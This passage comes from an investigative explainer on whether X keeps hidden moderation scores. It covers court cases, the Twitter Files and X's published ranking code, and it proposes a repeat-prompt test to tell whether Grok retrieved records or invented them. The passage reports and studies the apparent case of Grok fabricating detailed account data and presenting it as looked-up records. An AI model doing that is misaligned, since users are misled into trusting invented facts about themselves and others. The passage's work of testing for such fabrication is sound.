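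The conversation does support the narrower conclusion that Grok could probably retrieve current public posts in early 2025 and would add technical details that it had not retrieved. Over the next eleven months, Grok 4 replaced Grok 3, and Grok 4.1 followed in November. xAI promoted Grok 4.1 Fast for its skill at calling tools, and VentureBeat reported that a new set of tools for programmers let the model work with live data from X. By January, Grok was therefore probably better at retrieving real posts and profiles, and its account analyses would have contained more accurate information. An invented score would then be harder to spot, because the accurate details around it would make it seem credible.

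### A better test

A commenter in the thread copied on frontpage proposed sourcing, reproducing or discarding any claim that comes from a chatbot. Almost nobody seems to have tried to reproduce Grok's claims systematically. VICE's control is the only one in the published accounts of the episode. No one appears to have published repeated scores for the same account, or a comparison of Grok's output with an account holder's own records.

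Such a test would be inexpensive, requiring perhaps ten accounts whose owners agree to take part and one fixed prompt. The tester would give Grok the prompt 20 times for each account, each time in a new conversation with memory off, and keep every answer, including refusals. This matters because people share the outputs that startle them, so a hundred links to dramatic scores could come from a thousand attempts, most of them unremarkable.

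Repetition helps because a stored number stays the same. If X rates an account at 72, then 20 lookups within an hour should return 72 every time, or very nearly, allowing for an update in the middle. A number that the model makes up will tend to vary, because the software picks each token partly by chance. Here are two invented sets of results for accounts A and B:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
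| First set | 34, 61, 48, 72, 45 (average 52) | 55, 39, 66, 47, 58 (average 53) |
| Second set | 71, 74, 70, 73, 72 (average 72) | 12, 15, 11, 14, 13 (average 13) |

In the first set, the scores for A are spread over 38 points, while the two accounts' averages differ by only one, so the scores are random and carry no information about the account. In the second set, Grok gives A and B clearly different scores, but the scores for each account still vary slightly. This is what one would expect if Grok read each account's posts and judged them anew each time. Many users would take the second set as proof of a hidden score, so a tester has to check the small differences between repeated scores for the same account as well as the large difference between accounts.

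Perfect agreement would not prove that Grok was reading a stored score either, because a model can default to one number and may give 85 to every account that swears a lot. The field names are even weaker evidence, because everyone who copies the same prompt gives Grok the same starting point. Wide variation can rule out a stored score fairly decisively, but the tester can only show that one exists with facts that Grok could not have worked out from public posts.

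Bell reported on the first version of X's Under the hood report in August 2026. Since about the start of November, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), account holders have been able to see which of their posts carry labels limiting their visibility. A tester can therefore ask Grok which of an account's posts have labels and check Grok's answer against that list.

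A test of whether Grok can identify the posts X labelled is fairer if it compares Grok with another language model that sees the same posts and has no connection to X, rather than with random guessing. Suppose an account made 200 posts in a month and X labelled five of them. Five random picks would get an average of 0.125 right, so even two correct picks by Grok would look impressive. But Grok can read the posts and choose the nastiest, and X's systems may well have done the same. If Grok and the other model each get three right, Grok has shown good judgement but no inside knowledge. The most informative posts would be harmless ones that X had labelled by mistake, such as a recipe it took for spam, because Grok would have no reason to pick them unless it could read the records.

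The owners would have to keep their lists to themselves until the test was over. If someone has already complained on X about a label, Grok can find the complaint.

The expected results would look roughly like this:

| Trial | If Grok reads stored records | If it judges public posts | If it makes the data up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account, 20 new conversations | The same score | Similar scores | Scattered scores |
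| An account name that does not exist | No record | No posts to judge | Possibly a full report |
| An invented field name | No such field, or the usual record | A judgement under the new name | A full report |
| Which posts have labels | Correct, including the odd ones | The most offensive posts | About as good as chance |

Real results could be mixed, because Grok can judge posts and make up the rest of a report in the same answer. The trial with a non-existent account is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to share private data. If Grok reports that such an account is under "Extreme" suppression, it certainly did not look up a record.

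The service for programmers allows two further checks. A tester can send the January prompt to Grok with all tools switched off. The model then can't fetch anything, so the share of attempts that still produce a full moderation report directly measures the rate that the earlier example assumed was 90%. A tester can also switch on the X search tool and use the log of tool calls to see what Grok fetched before it answered. If the log shows only 44 posts and three profiles, but the answer includes a hidden reputation score, Grok almost certainly took the score from that material or made it up. Restricting keyword and semantic searches to posts from before January 2026 keeps most of the screenshots out of the results. xAI notes that the date limits do not apply when the model fetches a thread, so the tester would still need to check the log for fetched threads.

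These checks would test a newer model than the one people questioned in January, and its standing instructions would differ from those of the Grok inside X. A negative result now would make it more likely that Grok invented its answers in January, but would not prove it. Account owners can't check those answers against the Under the hood report, because it did not exist then and covers only the previous month.

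It may still be possible to check the original outputs by comparing reports. VICE found that people could open the old reports through their shared links, and more than one user probably asked about the same popular account. If two reports from the same day show different scores for the same account, at least one of the scores did not come from a stored record.

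## Leaked screens, court rulings and legal rights to an explanation

Journalists published internal screenshots in 2022, and Dutch courts ordered X to disclose records. Both are better evidence about limits on accounts than Grok's answers, because no chatbot produced them.

### Account tags in the Twitter Files

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave several journalists access to internal documents, which they wrote about in a series called the "Twitter Files". One of them, Bari Weiss, published the second instalment that December. The Washington Examiner reported that she had posted what seemed to be screenshots from Twitter's system, showing users' profiles with tags for restrictions.

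ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) describes three of them. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford academic who argued that Covid lockdowns would harm children, was on a "Trends Blacklist", which stopped his tweets from trending. The talk show host Dan Bongino had a "Search Blacklist" tag, and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had a "Do Not Amplify" tag.

The screenshots are good evidence that Twitter limited whole accounts and that staff could see which ones. They aren't evidence of a moderation score, because the tags are words that an account either has or lacks, not ratings of its offensiveness from 1 to 100. Weiss wrote only that Bongino had the tag "at one point", not how long he had it. Three accounts picked by a journalist also can't show how common the tags were, or whether Twitter used them more against conservatives than against others.

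Twitter had disclosed part of this. In 2018 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would identify accounts likely to disrupt conversations, to protect what the company called the "health" of those conversations. According to Axios' *Musk's second "Twitter Files" claims "secret blacklists"* (2022), Twitter had long said it might make tweets by rule-breaking users less visible, but had not always disclosed when it did so or who decided.

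Twitter also denied that it shadowbanned anyone, but it defined the word more narrowly than Weiss did. Weiss used it for any undisclosed limit, as users generally do. Twitter's executives had defined it in 2018 as secretly making a person's posts impossible for anyone else to find. Bongino's followers could still see his posts, so he was shadowbanned by Weiss's definition but not by Twitter's. Soave (2022) wrote in *Bari Weiss Twitter Files Reveal Systematic 'Blacklisting' of Disfavored Content* that employees had indicated the practice was real and common, "at least by some definitions".

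All this happened under Twitter's earlier management, and the company has since changed its rules and much of its software. The tags therefore aren't evidence of what X was doing in January 2026. They help explain why Grok's outputs sounded plausible, since the public had known about such tags for three years.

### The restriction on Danny Mekić

In 2023 Twitter promised to put public labels on posts whose reach it limited. Later that year X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher and paying subscriber, without telling him. The promise did not strictly cover his case, because it applied to posts, at first only for hateful conduct, and X had restricted his whole account under its policy on child abuse. X began testing the Under the hood report in August 2026, nearly three years after it restricted his account.

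Mekić had shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated system flagged it. X later acknowledged three effects on his account:

- X no longer suggested it when other users began typing its name to mention it.
- His posts did not appear in search results.
- His posts did not appear in the timelines of people who did not follow him.

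He found out because other users told him they couldn't find him. The two court rulings give this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | X's system flags the post and restricts the account |
| 13 October | Mekić complains to X and requests his personal data |
| 15 October | X sends a standard reply saying that a specialist will review his request |
| 16 October | X reviews the post, finds no violation and lifts the restriction without telling him |
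| 14 November | X refers him to parts of its privacy policy |
| 12 January 2024 | X's lawyer names the post that caused the restriction |

X also produced an email dated 14 November 2023. The email described in general terms how X detected child exploitation material, and mentioned safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers. Mekić, a researcher, disputed receiving the email. He had published an article in a national newspaper two days after X restricted his account.

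### The ruling under the Digital Services Act

Mekić brought two cases in Amsterdam and argued both himself. One was a small claim under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 17 requires a platform to give a user clear and specific reasons when it restricts the visibility of their content for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms.

X argued that it had restricted an account and not any specific content. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this argument on 5 July 2024, because making an account less visible also makes each of its posts less visible. The January claim was also about accounts. Under the court's reasoning, if X had limited an account because its posts broke the rules, it could not have avoided Article 17 by applying the limit to the account instead of the posts.

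The court also rejected X's argument that notices to users would be disproportionate on so large a platform. The Act puts additional transparency duties on large platforms, and X had not shown that sending notices would be difficult. X's messages did not meet the requirements either. The October 2023 reply did not mention a restriction, and the January 2024 letter did not explain the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it.

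The court concluded that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reasons. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, overstated the result by reporting that the court had declared a violation of the article. The court did declare a breach of contract. X had relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time for any reason, which the court found unfair to consumers. It awarded Mekić $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription.

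Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called this the first award of damages under the Act, but the court based the sum on the contract. The court also ordered X to give Mekić an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000.

### What X had to disclose

The other case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Mekić asked for his reputation scores, his labels, any blacklist entries and his record in Guano, an internal X system that lists every action taken on an account in date order.

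The district court, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), ruled on 4 July 2024 that X had not answered properly, because a link to a privacy policy does not let a person check what a company has done with their data. The court also treated the restriction as an automated decision, since X imposed it without human involvement. It found that the decision could affect Mekić significantly, because he used the account professionally and X had linked him to suspected child abuse. X therefore had to explain the decision as well as hand over the data.

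The court dealt with his specific requests separately:

| Request | X's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | It did not use them | Refused, for lack of evidence that Mekić was on one |
| Reputation scores and labels | It did not use them | X must give access |
| Guano record | It existed, but contained trade secrets | X must give access |

The decision on scores and labels is the closest a court has come to the January claim. X denied using either, but the court found the denial unconvincing because Mekić had submitted images of accounts with labels. The court did not cite any image of a reputation score, so its order is much weaker evidence that X had scores than that it had labels. The images may have come from the Twitter Files, in which case the ruling adds little independent evidence.

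The ruling also put the phrase "reputation scores" into the public record eighteen months before Grok produced a field called `hidden_reputation_score`. English-language reports, including Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, used the phrase too. Grok could have picked up the idea from text like this.

X had one month to comply or it would owe €4,000 a day. In August 2024 it offered Mekić some information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done all it could. The court rejected this in March 2025 because X was able to comply and had chosen to provide only limited information, Pinsent Masons reported. Mekić had told X that he would not collect the money for the time being.

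X released its notes from Guano but blacked out large parts and appealed. It argued that readers could use the notes to work out how its moderation, spam filters and advertising settings operate. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš disputed this in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (2025), an expert opinion supporting Mekić. They argued that Guano records results, such as the type of alert and the measure taken, and not the logic that produced them. They had not seen the notes.

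The judges of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did read the unredacted notes, and in April 2026 they largely agreed with Mekić. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) has the best description of the notes, which included labels for content unsuitable for work, a few spam labels (some of them outdated), and data on account security. X could withhold only employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because the times might help people who run bots. It still had to give the day of each action.

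The notes also contained labels from the advertising system, which ICTRecht says merely reflected "a level of reliability". Of everything in the case, these labels look most like a rating of an account. But a level could be as simple as high or low, and reliability for advertising is different from offensiveness. ICTRecht does not mention any effect on reach.

Its summary does not mention a score from 1 to 100 either. This slightly lowers the chance that X had one, because a score that X gave to every account would probably have left some trace in Mekić's records. But the summary is short, and Guano is a log of actions, so X could store a current score elsewhere. X could also have introduced a score after the 2023 restriction.

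In June 2026 the Dutch state secretary for justice answered questions from members of parliament about the judgment. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, van Bruggen (2026) wrote that the judgment took effect immediately, but that Mekić would have to go back to the civil courts if X did not comply. She considered the judgment an application of existing law, not a new interpretation.

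### Which right would reveal a moderation score

If X did give an account a moderation score of 85, three rights under EU law could apply, each entitling the account's owner to very different information.

| Right | What X must provide | Would the owner learn the score? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Reasons for a particular restriction, without being asked | Possibly, if the score led to the restriction |
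| DSA, Article 27 | The main criteria of its recommender systems, in its terms | No, but the terms might reveal that scores exist |
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of the user's personal data, on request | Yes, unless X can justify withholding it |

Article 17 applies to restrictions, so X could calculate and store a score without having to tell anyone. If X used the score to limit posts that broke its rules, it would have to state the facts behind the decision and whether it had used automated means, but not necessarily the score itself. If the score only moved posts down the For You feed because X expected people to dislike them, X could argue that the article did not apply, since nobody had broken a rule.

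The duty to give users reasons also has an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. In the Netherlands, X took 4,532,028 moderation measures under its own rules between October 2024 and March 2025 and only 1,506 on legal grounds, according to figures Irion and colleagues took from X's transparency report. About 97% of the measures under its own rules were automated actions against spam and platform manipulation. Because of the exception, X may not owe the affected users reasons for many of these actions.

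Article 27 concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see. A platform must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why, along with any options users have to change them. If X's ranking depended heavily on an offensiveness score for each account, its terms should mention the score but would not have to list anyone's result. The explanation is also meant for people reading the feed, whereas the January claim was about people whose posts were missing from it.

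Article 15 of the GDPR fits the claim best. EU courts interpret "personal data" broadly, including opinions and assessments of a person, and European data protection authorities also count the results of algorithms. A score attached to an identifiable person's account would clearly qualify. To request it, the account's owner doesn't need to show that X limited the account or give any reason.

The same article gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them significantly. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about automated credit assessment. As Irion and colleagues explain, the company must describe how it reached the particular decision in terms a non-expert can understand. It does not have to hand over the mathematical formula. For the score of 85, X might have to say that repeated insults had raised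 it, but not how many points each insult added.

A user in the EU could therefore have checked Grok's output in January 2026 by asking X for any score or reach label on the account. A matching number in X's reply would have been far stronger evidence than another chatbot answer. A reply without a score would have been harder to interpret, because X told a court it used no labels and the appeal judges later found labels in X's notes. Mekić's case took two and a half years from his request to the appeal judgment, and few people would spend that long checking a screenshot.

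### Users outside the EU

The Digital Services Act protects users who are in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Whether the GDPR applies also depends on which company handles the data. In a case about sexualised images made with Grok, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) found that an Irish company runs X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, while the American company X Corp. runs it elsewhere. An American who uses X in the United States generally cannot rely on either law.

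Some places outside the EU grant similar rights. The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR, including the right of access, when it left the EU. California lets residents ask a company for the personal information it has collected about them, including inferences it has used to build a profile. Those inferences could well include a moderation score. Where no such law exists, users depend on what X chooses to show them.

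Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms send copies of their statements of reasons, without personal details, to a public database run by the European Commission. Anyone can use it to see which kinds of restriction X reports, but not what X has done to a particular account.

### The Commission's proceedings against X

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists the Commission's three reasons: the blue check misled users about whether X had verified an account, X's public archive of advertisements fell short of the rules, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these concerns hidden limits on accounts, so the fine is not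 evidence for the January claim.

The Commission's next step, on 26 January 2026, had more to do with reach. The Commission opened a new investigation into the risks of building Grok's functions into X and extended its 2023 proceedings to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension includes X's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system", as quoted in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026).

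The decision to investigate came five days after Stew Peters's post about the supposed scores. The model that ranks posts is separate from the chatbot, so the timing alone does not show that the two events are connected. The decision is not a finding that X broke the law. The Commission can demand internal documents and explanations of X's algorithms, so it could find out whether the new system scores accounts. It does not have to publish everything it learns, and the proceedings do not entitle individual users to see any scores for their own accounts.

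## X's published code and label reports

X published part of its ranking software in 2023 and much more in 2026. In August 2026 it also began giving some users a file that counts the labels on their posts. If Grok was copying real records in January, the fields it listed should resemble what X later released. A few do loosely resemble it. X's code refers to the reputation of accounts, and a model in the Grok family scores replies. But the most detailed descriptions of the code include no score from 1 to 100 for how offensive an account is.

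### The reputation score in the 2023 code

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Musk presented the release as radical transparency that would expose any shadowbanning, and Fortune (2023) reported that developers and reporters rushed to GitHub to read it.

They found a component called Tweepcred, which X describes in its guide to the code as a "Page-Rank algorithm for calculating X User reputation". PageRank is the method Google first used to rank web pages. Applied to accounts, it gives a high score to an account if high-scoring accounts link to it, for example by following it. In its simplest form:

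score(A) = (1 − d) / N + d × the sum of score(B) / links(B)

N is the number of accounts, and the sum covers every account B that links to A. links(B) is the number of accounts B links to, and B's score is split equally among them. The constant d is usually 0.85.

Suppose there are only three accounts. Ann and Bob both follow Cat, Cat follows Ann, and nobody follows Bob. The formula gives Cat 0.49, Ann 0.46 and Bob 0.05. Ann has only one follower but scores almost as high as Cat, because Cat has a high score and passes all of it to her.

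Twitter used a weighted version and scaled the results from 0 to 100, according to Clayton Bax, whose posts analysing X's code include Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026). Twitter also lowered the scores of accounts that followed many people but had few followers.

The company did once calculate a score for each account, called Tweepcred, on almost the same scale as the one in the January claim. But Tweepcred measured an account's standing in the network, and its formula doesn't depend on what anyone posts. A hateful account with a large following could score 90 and a polite newcomer 5, whereas a moderation score would rank the newcomer higher.

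Tweepcred had also been public for almost three years when Grok produced a field called `hidden_reputation_score`, so the idea of a reputation score could have come from public text.

The 2023 code handled objectionable content separately. X's guide lists models for detecting sexual or abusive posts and a component called visibility-filters. This component could remove a post from the feed, show it with a notice or rank it lower, and its stated purposes included complying with the law and protecting revenue. The January outputs list reputation, offensiveness and reach together in one block for each account.

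### How people misread it

Twitter said that it had left out any code that would compromise users' safety and privacy or its ability to protect the platform from bad actors. It didn't release the trained models either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains that the code doesn't directly specify how to rank tweets, because models learn that from data on users' past behavior. Without the models, even someone who had read all the published code couldn't have worked out where a particular tweet would rank.

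People drew conclusions from flags in X's published code that marked whether Musk had written a tweet and whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican. Bax notes that press reports widely described these flags as tools for testing or monitoring. Although the flags look like political favouritism, their presence in the code does not show that they affected anyone's reach.

The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by four for people in the same network and by two for others. Bax reports that the Knight Institute cautioned that this multiplied a tweet's score, not its audience. For example, a tweet whose score rises from 3 to 12 overtakes competing tweets that all score between 5 and 10, but it doesn't move up if they all score above 20.

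Another reading came from a file that listed the value of different kinds of engagement. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, took the file to mean that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. In a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement, these numbers are weights on the chance that a particular reader will reply, not points added directly for each reply a post already has.

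The GitHub page for this code shows 31 sets of changes and uses the name X, which the company adopted after the release, so Social Media Today's statement that the company never updated the code is slightly too strong. Bax's phrase "largely dormant" is more accurate. By January 2026 the code was a poor guide to the live system.

### The releases of January, May and August 2026

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days, including all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends. He said X would repeat this every four weeks, with notes on the changes. X published the code on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

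Stew Peters's post about the supposed scores followed on 21 January. X's algorithm was already in the news that week, which may explain some of the interest in the claim. Grok, which can search X, also had plenty of recent posts about ranking and suppression to draw on.

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the introduction to the January code, describes a system that collects posts from followed accounts and others and ranks them all with a "Grok-based transformer". A transformer is the kind of neural network that language models use, and xAI adapted this one from the code of Grok-1, an early Grok model. The ranking model and the chatbot share a design but are separate systems.

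X removed the numerical weights from the January release, citing security. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expressed doubt that publishing part of the code would bring clarity and described Grok's role in the ranking as unclear. Users soon shared tips for increasing their reach, but the researcher Thickstun told Dataconomy, "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released." One of the few usable details was that the system filters out posts more than a day old.

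The promised four-week updates did not come. The next release, on 15 May, contained a program that runs the ranking process from start to finish, along with "mini Phoenix", a small version of the model that ranks posts. xAI's documentation says that the production model has more layers and wider embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent posts and users), but not how much larger it is. Bax considers the small model a demonstration. Outsiders can study how it works but can't use it to reproduce anyone's feed.

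In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the software developer Mehmet Aras describes going through the public repository file by file. In his copy, the main feed program depended on a missing module in 16 files and would not compile. He found only a guide in the Phoenix folder, which conflicts with Bax's account of a program that runs. Perhaps the two had different versions, or Aras's copy was incomplete.

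The 13 August release was the most relevant to suppression. X said it was publishing the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed, along with the Under the hood report, so that people could "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". The new material included the ranking weights, the order in which filters run and families of safety rules.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists parts that X did not publish, including some rule files, the live ranking model, the advertising auction and the prompts for the language models that assess posts. It also reports that X had replaced several severity cutoffs, the values at which rules start to act, with 9.99. Readers can therefore see that these rules depend on severity, but not how severe a post must be to trigger them.

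The withheld prompts matter more to the January claim than most of the other omissions. According to a code comment cited in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, X excluded them to "reduce gameability". Bax also quotes a news report that X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations. If X did rate posts or accounts for offensiveness, the ratings would most likely be in those systems.

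### How X ranks a post

X's published code and the guides to it describe roughly this sequence:

1. The system collects candidate posts from accounts the reader follows and from others.
2. It filters some out, such as posts that are too old. Before a post can compete for the attention of people who don't follow its author, it must also pass a check for spam, abuse and "do not amplify" labels.
3. For each remaining post, Phoenix predicts how likely this reader is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on.
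4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying it by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the author. It also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author in one batch.
6. It arranges the highest-scoring posts and inserts advertisements, suggested accounts and other items.

The fourth step is a simple formula:

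score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₙ × P(report)

The example below uses some of the August weights listed in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Mild post: chance | Points | Rude post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 10% | 0.0500 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.0200 | 2% | 0.0200 |
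| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.1500 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.4% | −0.1728 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 | 0.05% | −0.1170 |
| Total | | | 0.0534 | | −0.0698 |

The rude post is likely to get three times as many replies, but it ranks well below the mild one because its risk of complaints is slightly higher. If an author writes rude posts every day, the model will probably keep predicting complaints, and the author's reach will stay low. From the outside, this would look just like a penalty for a bad account score, even if X had stored no such score and attached no label.

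Foreground Digital points out that the weights also reflect how common each action is. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, but this doesn't mean one report cancels 468 likes, because the model predicts what the next reader will do and reports are very rare.

Labels can affect this process at different points. A spam label can exclude a post from recommendations to non-followers before ranking begins. A reply with a label can appear lower under the original post.

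A newer kind of label changes the score itself. In early December 2026, Mick described in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* labels that Grok's spam check puts on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, one of these labels stops predicted replies from counting when the system ranks the post. In the example, that label would remove the mild post's 0.05 points for replies and leave it with 0.0034. Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, thinks the change is live but couldn't confirm it because the final switch isn't in the public code.

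The same release contained a change that could easily make someone suspect a shadowban. X shows new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers to strangers as a trial, and it now limits the trial to people who read the post's language. Mick suspects that a post with only emojis or an image may not get the trial, since the system can't identify its language, in which case its author would lose views without having done anything offensive.

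### Grok-family models that judge posts

A system called Grox uses language models to assess posts. Aras found that its results for a post include a quality score, a description, topic categories, and a "slop score" ("slop" is a common term for low-quality AI content). There is also a score related to minors. The instructions that would define these scores are missing from the published code, so the code shows that X rates posts this way but not what earns a high or low rating.

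Grox also gives each reply a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account. In the August code, a version of Grok 4 Mini does the scoring, with a version of Grok 4.1 Fast as a backup. A score of 0 can trigger the label `RiskyHighVizReply`, which can limit the reply's reach. These details come from Bax's reading of the code, set out in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*.

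Grok-family models therefore do evaluate content on X, and their evaluations can affect reach, which supports part of what users believed in January. However, the published score applies to a single reply and has four possible values. An account with 300 replies could have 300 separate scores, and Bax describes no step that combines them into one number for the account.

A separate check for coordinated spam, in which several accounts work together to fill a conversation with replies, refers to a model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, rather than Grok. Bax could not tell which version. Ordinary code then discards the model's result if the newest reply isn't among the flagged posts, if the author of the original post has already replied to that person in the thread, or if the model has flagged only one post.

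X's databases can contain prose written by Grok. Where X's code saves a reason alongside a reply's score, it keeps the last 500 characters of the model's reasoning. Grox also produces a description of each post. A commenter on Hacker News had questioned the January outputs because they doubted that X would store long explanations in prose, but prose alone does not show that a record is fake. The January outputs still differed from these texts because they explained the character of a whole account.

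Aras also found a step in the code that can estimate the gender of the person opening the feed, with a confidence score, and a place for other demographic data. He couldn't see what X ultimately uses the estimate for. Unlike a moderation score, it concerns the feed's reader rather than the author, but it shows that X's systems can hold inferred information about users.

### A zero score without a label

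Bax noticed that some accounts can receive a reply score of zero without the label that normally goes with it. The relevant steps, greatly simplified, look like this:

```
if the reply's score is 0:
    if the author has a high reputation or a grey badge:
        leave out the label
    else:
        add the label RiskyHighVizReply
save the score
```

X gives grey badges to governments, their officials and multilateral organisations. The high-reputation accounts carry a flag called `high_page_rank_v2`, which Bax thinks is probably derived from Tweepcred. If so, X still had some measure of accounts' reputation in August 2026. That would be the published measure most similar to `hidden_reputation_score`, but it appears in the reply-spam code only as a yes-or-no flag, and it protects accounts from a penalty.

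In the last line, the program saves the score whether or not it has added the label. A ministry's reply could therefore have a stored score of zero that a report listing only labels would not show.

Bax first thought the exemption worked more simply. The earlier post, *Excluded to reduce gameability*, stated that X did not check replies under posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers for spam "at all". The later post corrects this to one type of check. Different filters handle other cases:

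| | Coordinated-spam check | Reply scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Size of accounts | The original author needs at least 1,000 followers | The original author or the person replied to needs more than 15,000 |
| Depth of the conversation | At least two levels | No such rule reported |
| High-reputation and grey-badge accounts | The check does not start for their replies | They can receive a score |
| Grok's own replies | Excluded | Not excluded |

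The unlabelled zero is therefore most likely in reply scoring, where an exempt account can reach the scoring step. It can also occur in the coordinated-spam check. For example, a ministry might reply early in a conversation, and the newest reply, from a suspicious account, can then trigger the check. If the model flags both replies, the ministry's reply gets a zero but no label.

Other readers of the code support part of Bax's reading. Aras independently found the scale from 0 to 3, and Mick wrote that X's reply-spam labels already skipped big accounts. Neither discusses whether the program saves the zero when it leaves out the label, so that step depends on Bax alone. Bax gives the exact version, 47c1bcd, and the names of the files and functions, so another programmer can easily check the reading.

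The evidence doesn't quite support the word "demoted". Bax shows that the program writes a ranking score of zero, which should push a reply down the list, but Aras couldn't tell from the public code where the reply score takes effect in the product. Bax also acknowledges that only X knows how often the exemption applies and that nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code matches the live system.

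Bax had not seen an "Under the hood" report and promised to narrow the claim if the reports included ranking scores. The first example a user published doesn't include any.

### The Under the hood report

Musk promised in December 2022 that Twitter would show people their "true account status", including whether the platform had shadowbanned them, why, and how they could appeal. X took more than three and a half years to release something similar. It first offered the report to randomly selected accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month.

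The Japanese developer behind Shadowban Scanner, an unofficial tool for detecting limits on X, got access by the end of August. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* reproduces the whole file for July 2026. Its main part, shortened, is:

```
"postLabels": [
  { "label": "SPAM_HIGH_RECALL",
    "posts": "2",
    "totalPostsInMonth": "383" } ],
"accountLabels": []
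```

The developer had made 383 posts. X had labelled two of them (0.52%) as possible spam and had put no labels on the account. According to the file, posts with this label do not appear in recommendations to people who don't follow the author.

In machine learning, a detector's recall is the share of its targets that it finds. A spam filter with high recall catches nearly all spam but usually flags more harmless posts too. If the label's name refers to this kind of recall, the two posts may well have been harmless. The label records that an automated system flagged the posts as possible spam, which is weak evidence that the developer was spamming.

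The file is easier to trust than the January outputs because it covers a stated period, gives totals that the user can check and links to the code that generates it. Its prose explains what each label means and is presumably the same for everyone who has that label, whereas Grok wrote a new description of each account.

Roboin Blog complained that the first version of the label report was hard for non-programmers to read, was already out of date when users got it, and did not identify the two labelled posts. X generated that file on 8 August to cover July. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that X added information in September on limits imposed to comply with local laws. The label report also names the country that asked for the restriction, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026). Since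 about November, users have been able to see which posts carry labels.

A report that shows no labels should not fully reassure people, because it leaves out the predictions that determine most of a post's ranking and, on Bax's reading, would miss some replies with a score of zero. Those missed replies come from accounts with high reputations or government badges, so their omission can't explain why a small account is getting fewer views.

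### The January fields beside the published ones

The table compares the fields in VICE's account of the January outputs with the nearest items in X's published material.

| January field | Nearest published item | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| `hidden_reputation_score` | Tweepcred in 2023, `high_page_rank_v2` in August 2026 | A partial match: both concern an account's reputation, but neither measures offensiveness |
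| `for_you_push_level` | Labels that keep a post out of recommendations | A loose match: the labels affect individual posts and have no overall "level" |
| `current_reach_suppression_severity` | Severity cutoffs in the safety rules | A weak match: the rules use severity, but nothing published rates an account from "None" to "Extreme" |
| `search_visibility` | X's stated policy of keeping some posts out of search | A match in policy only: Roboin Blog's report has no such field |
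| `reply_deboost_active` | The reply score and `RiskyHighVizReply` | The closest match in function: both concern lower reach for replies, but X's score is for one reply at a time |
| Subscription status | The boost for paying users in the 2023 code | A partial match: X used this fact in ranking, but it is absent from the label report |
| Advertising eligibility | None, since X withheld the advertising auction | Unknown |
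| The moderation score from 1 to 100 | Tweepcred's scale from 0 to 100 | A match in scale only |

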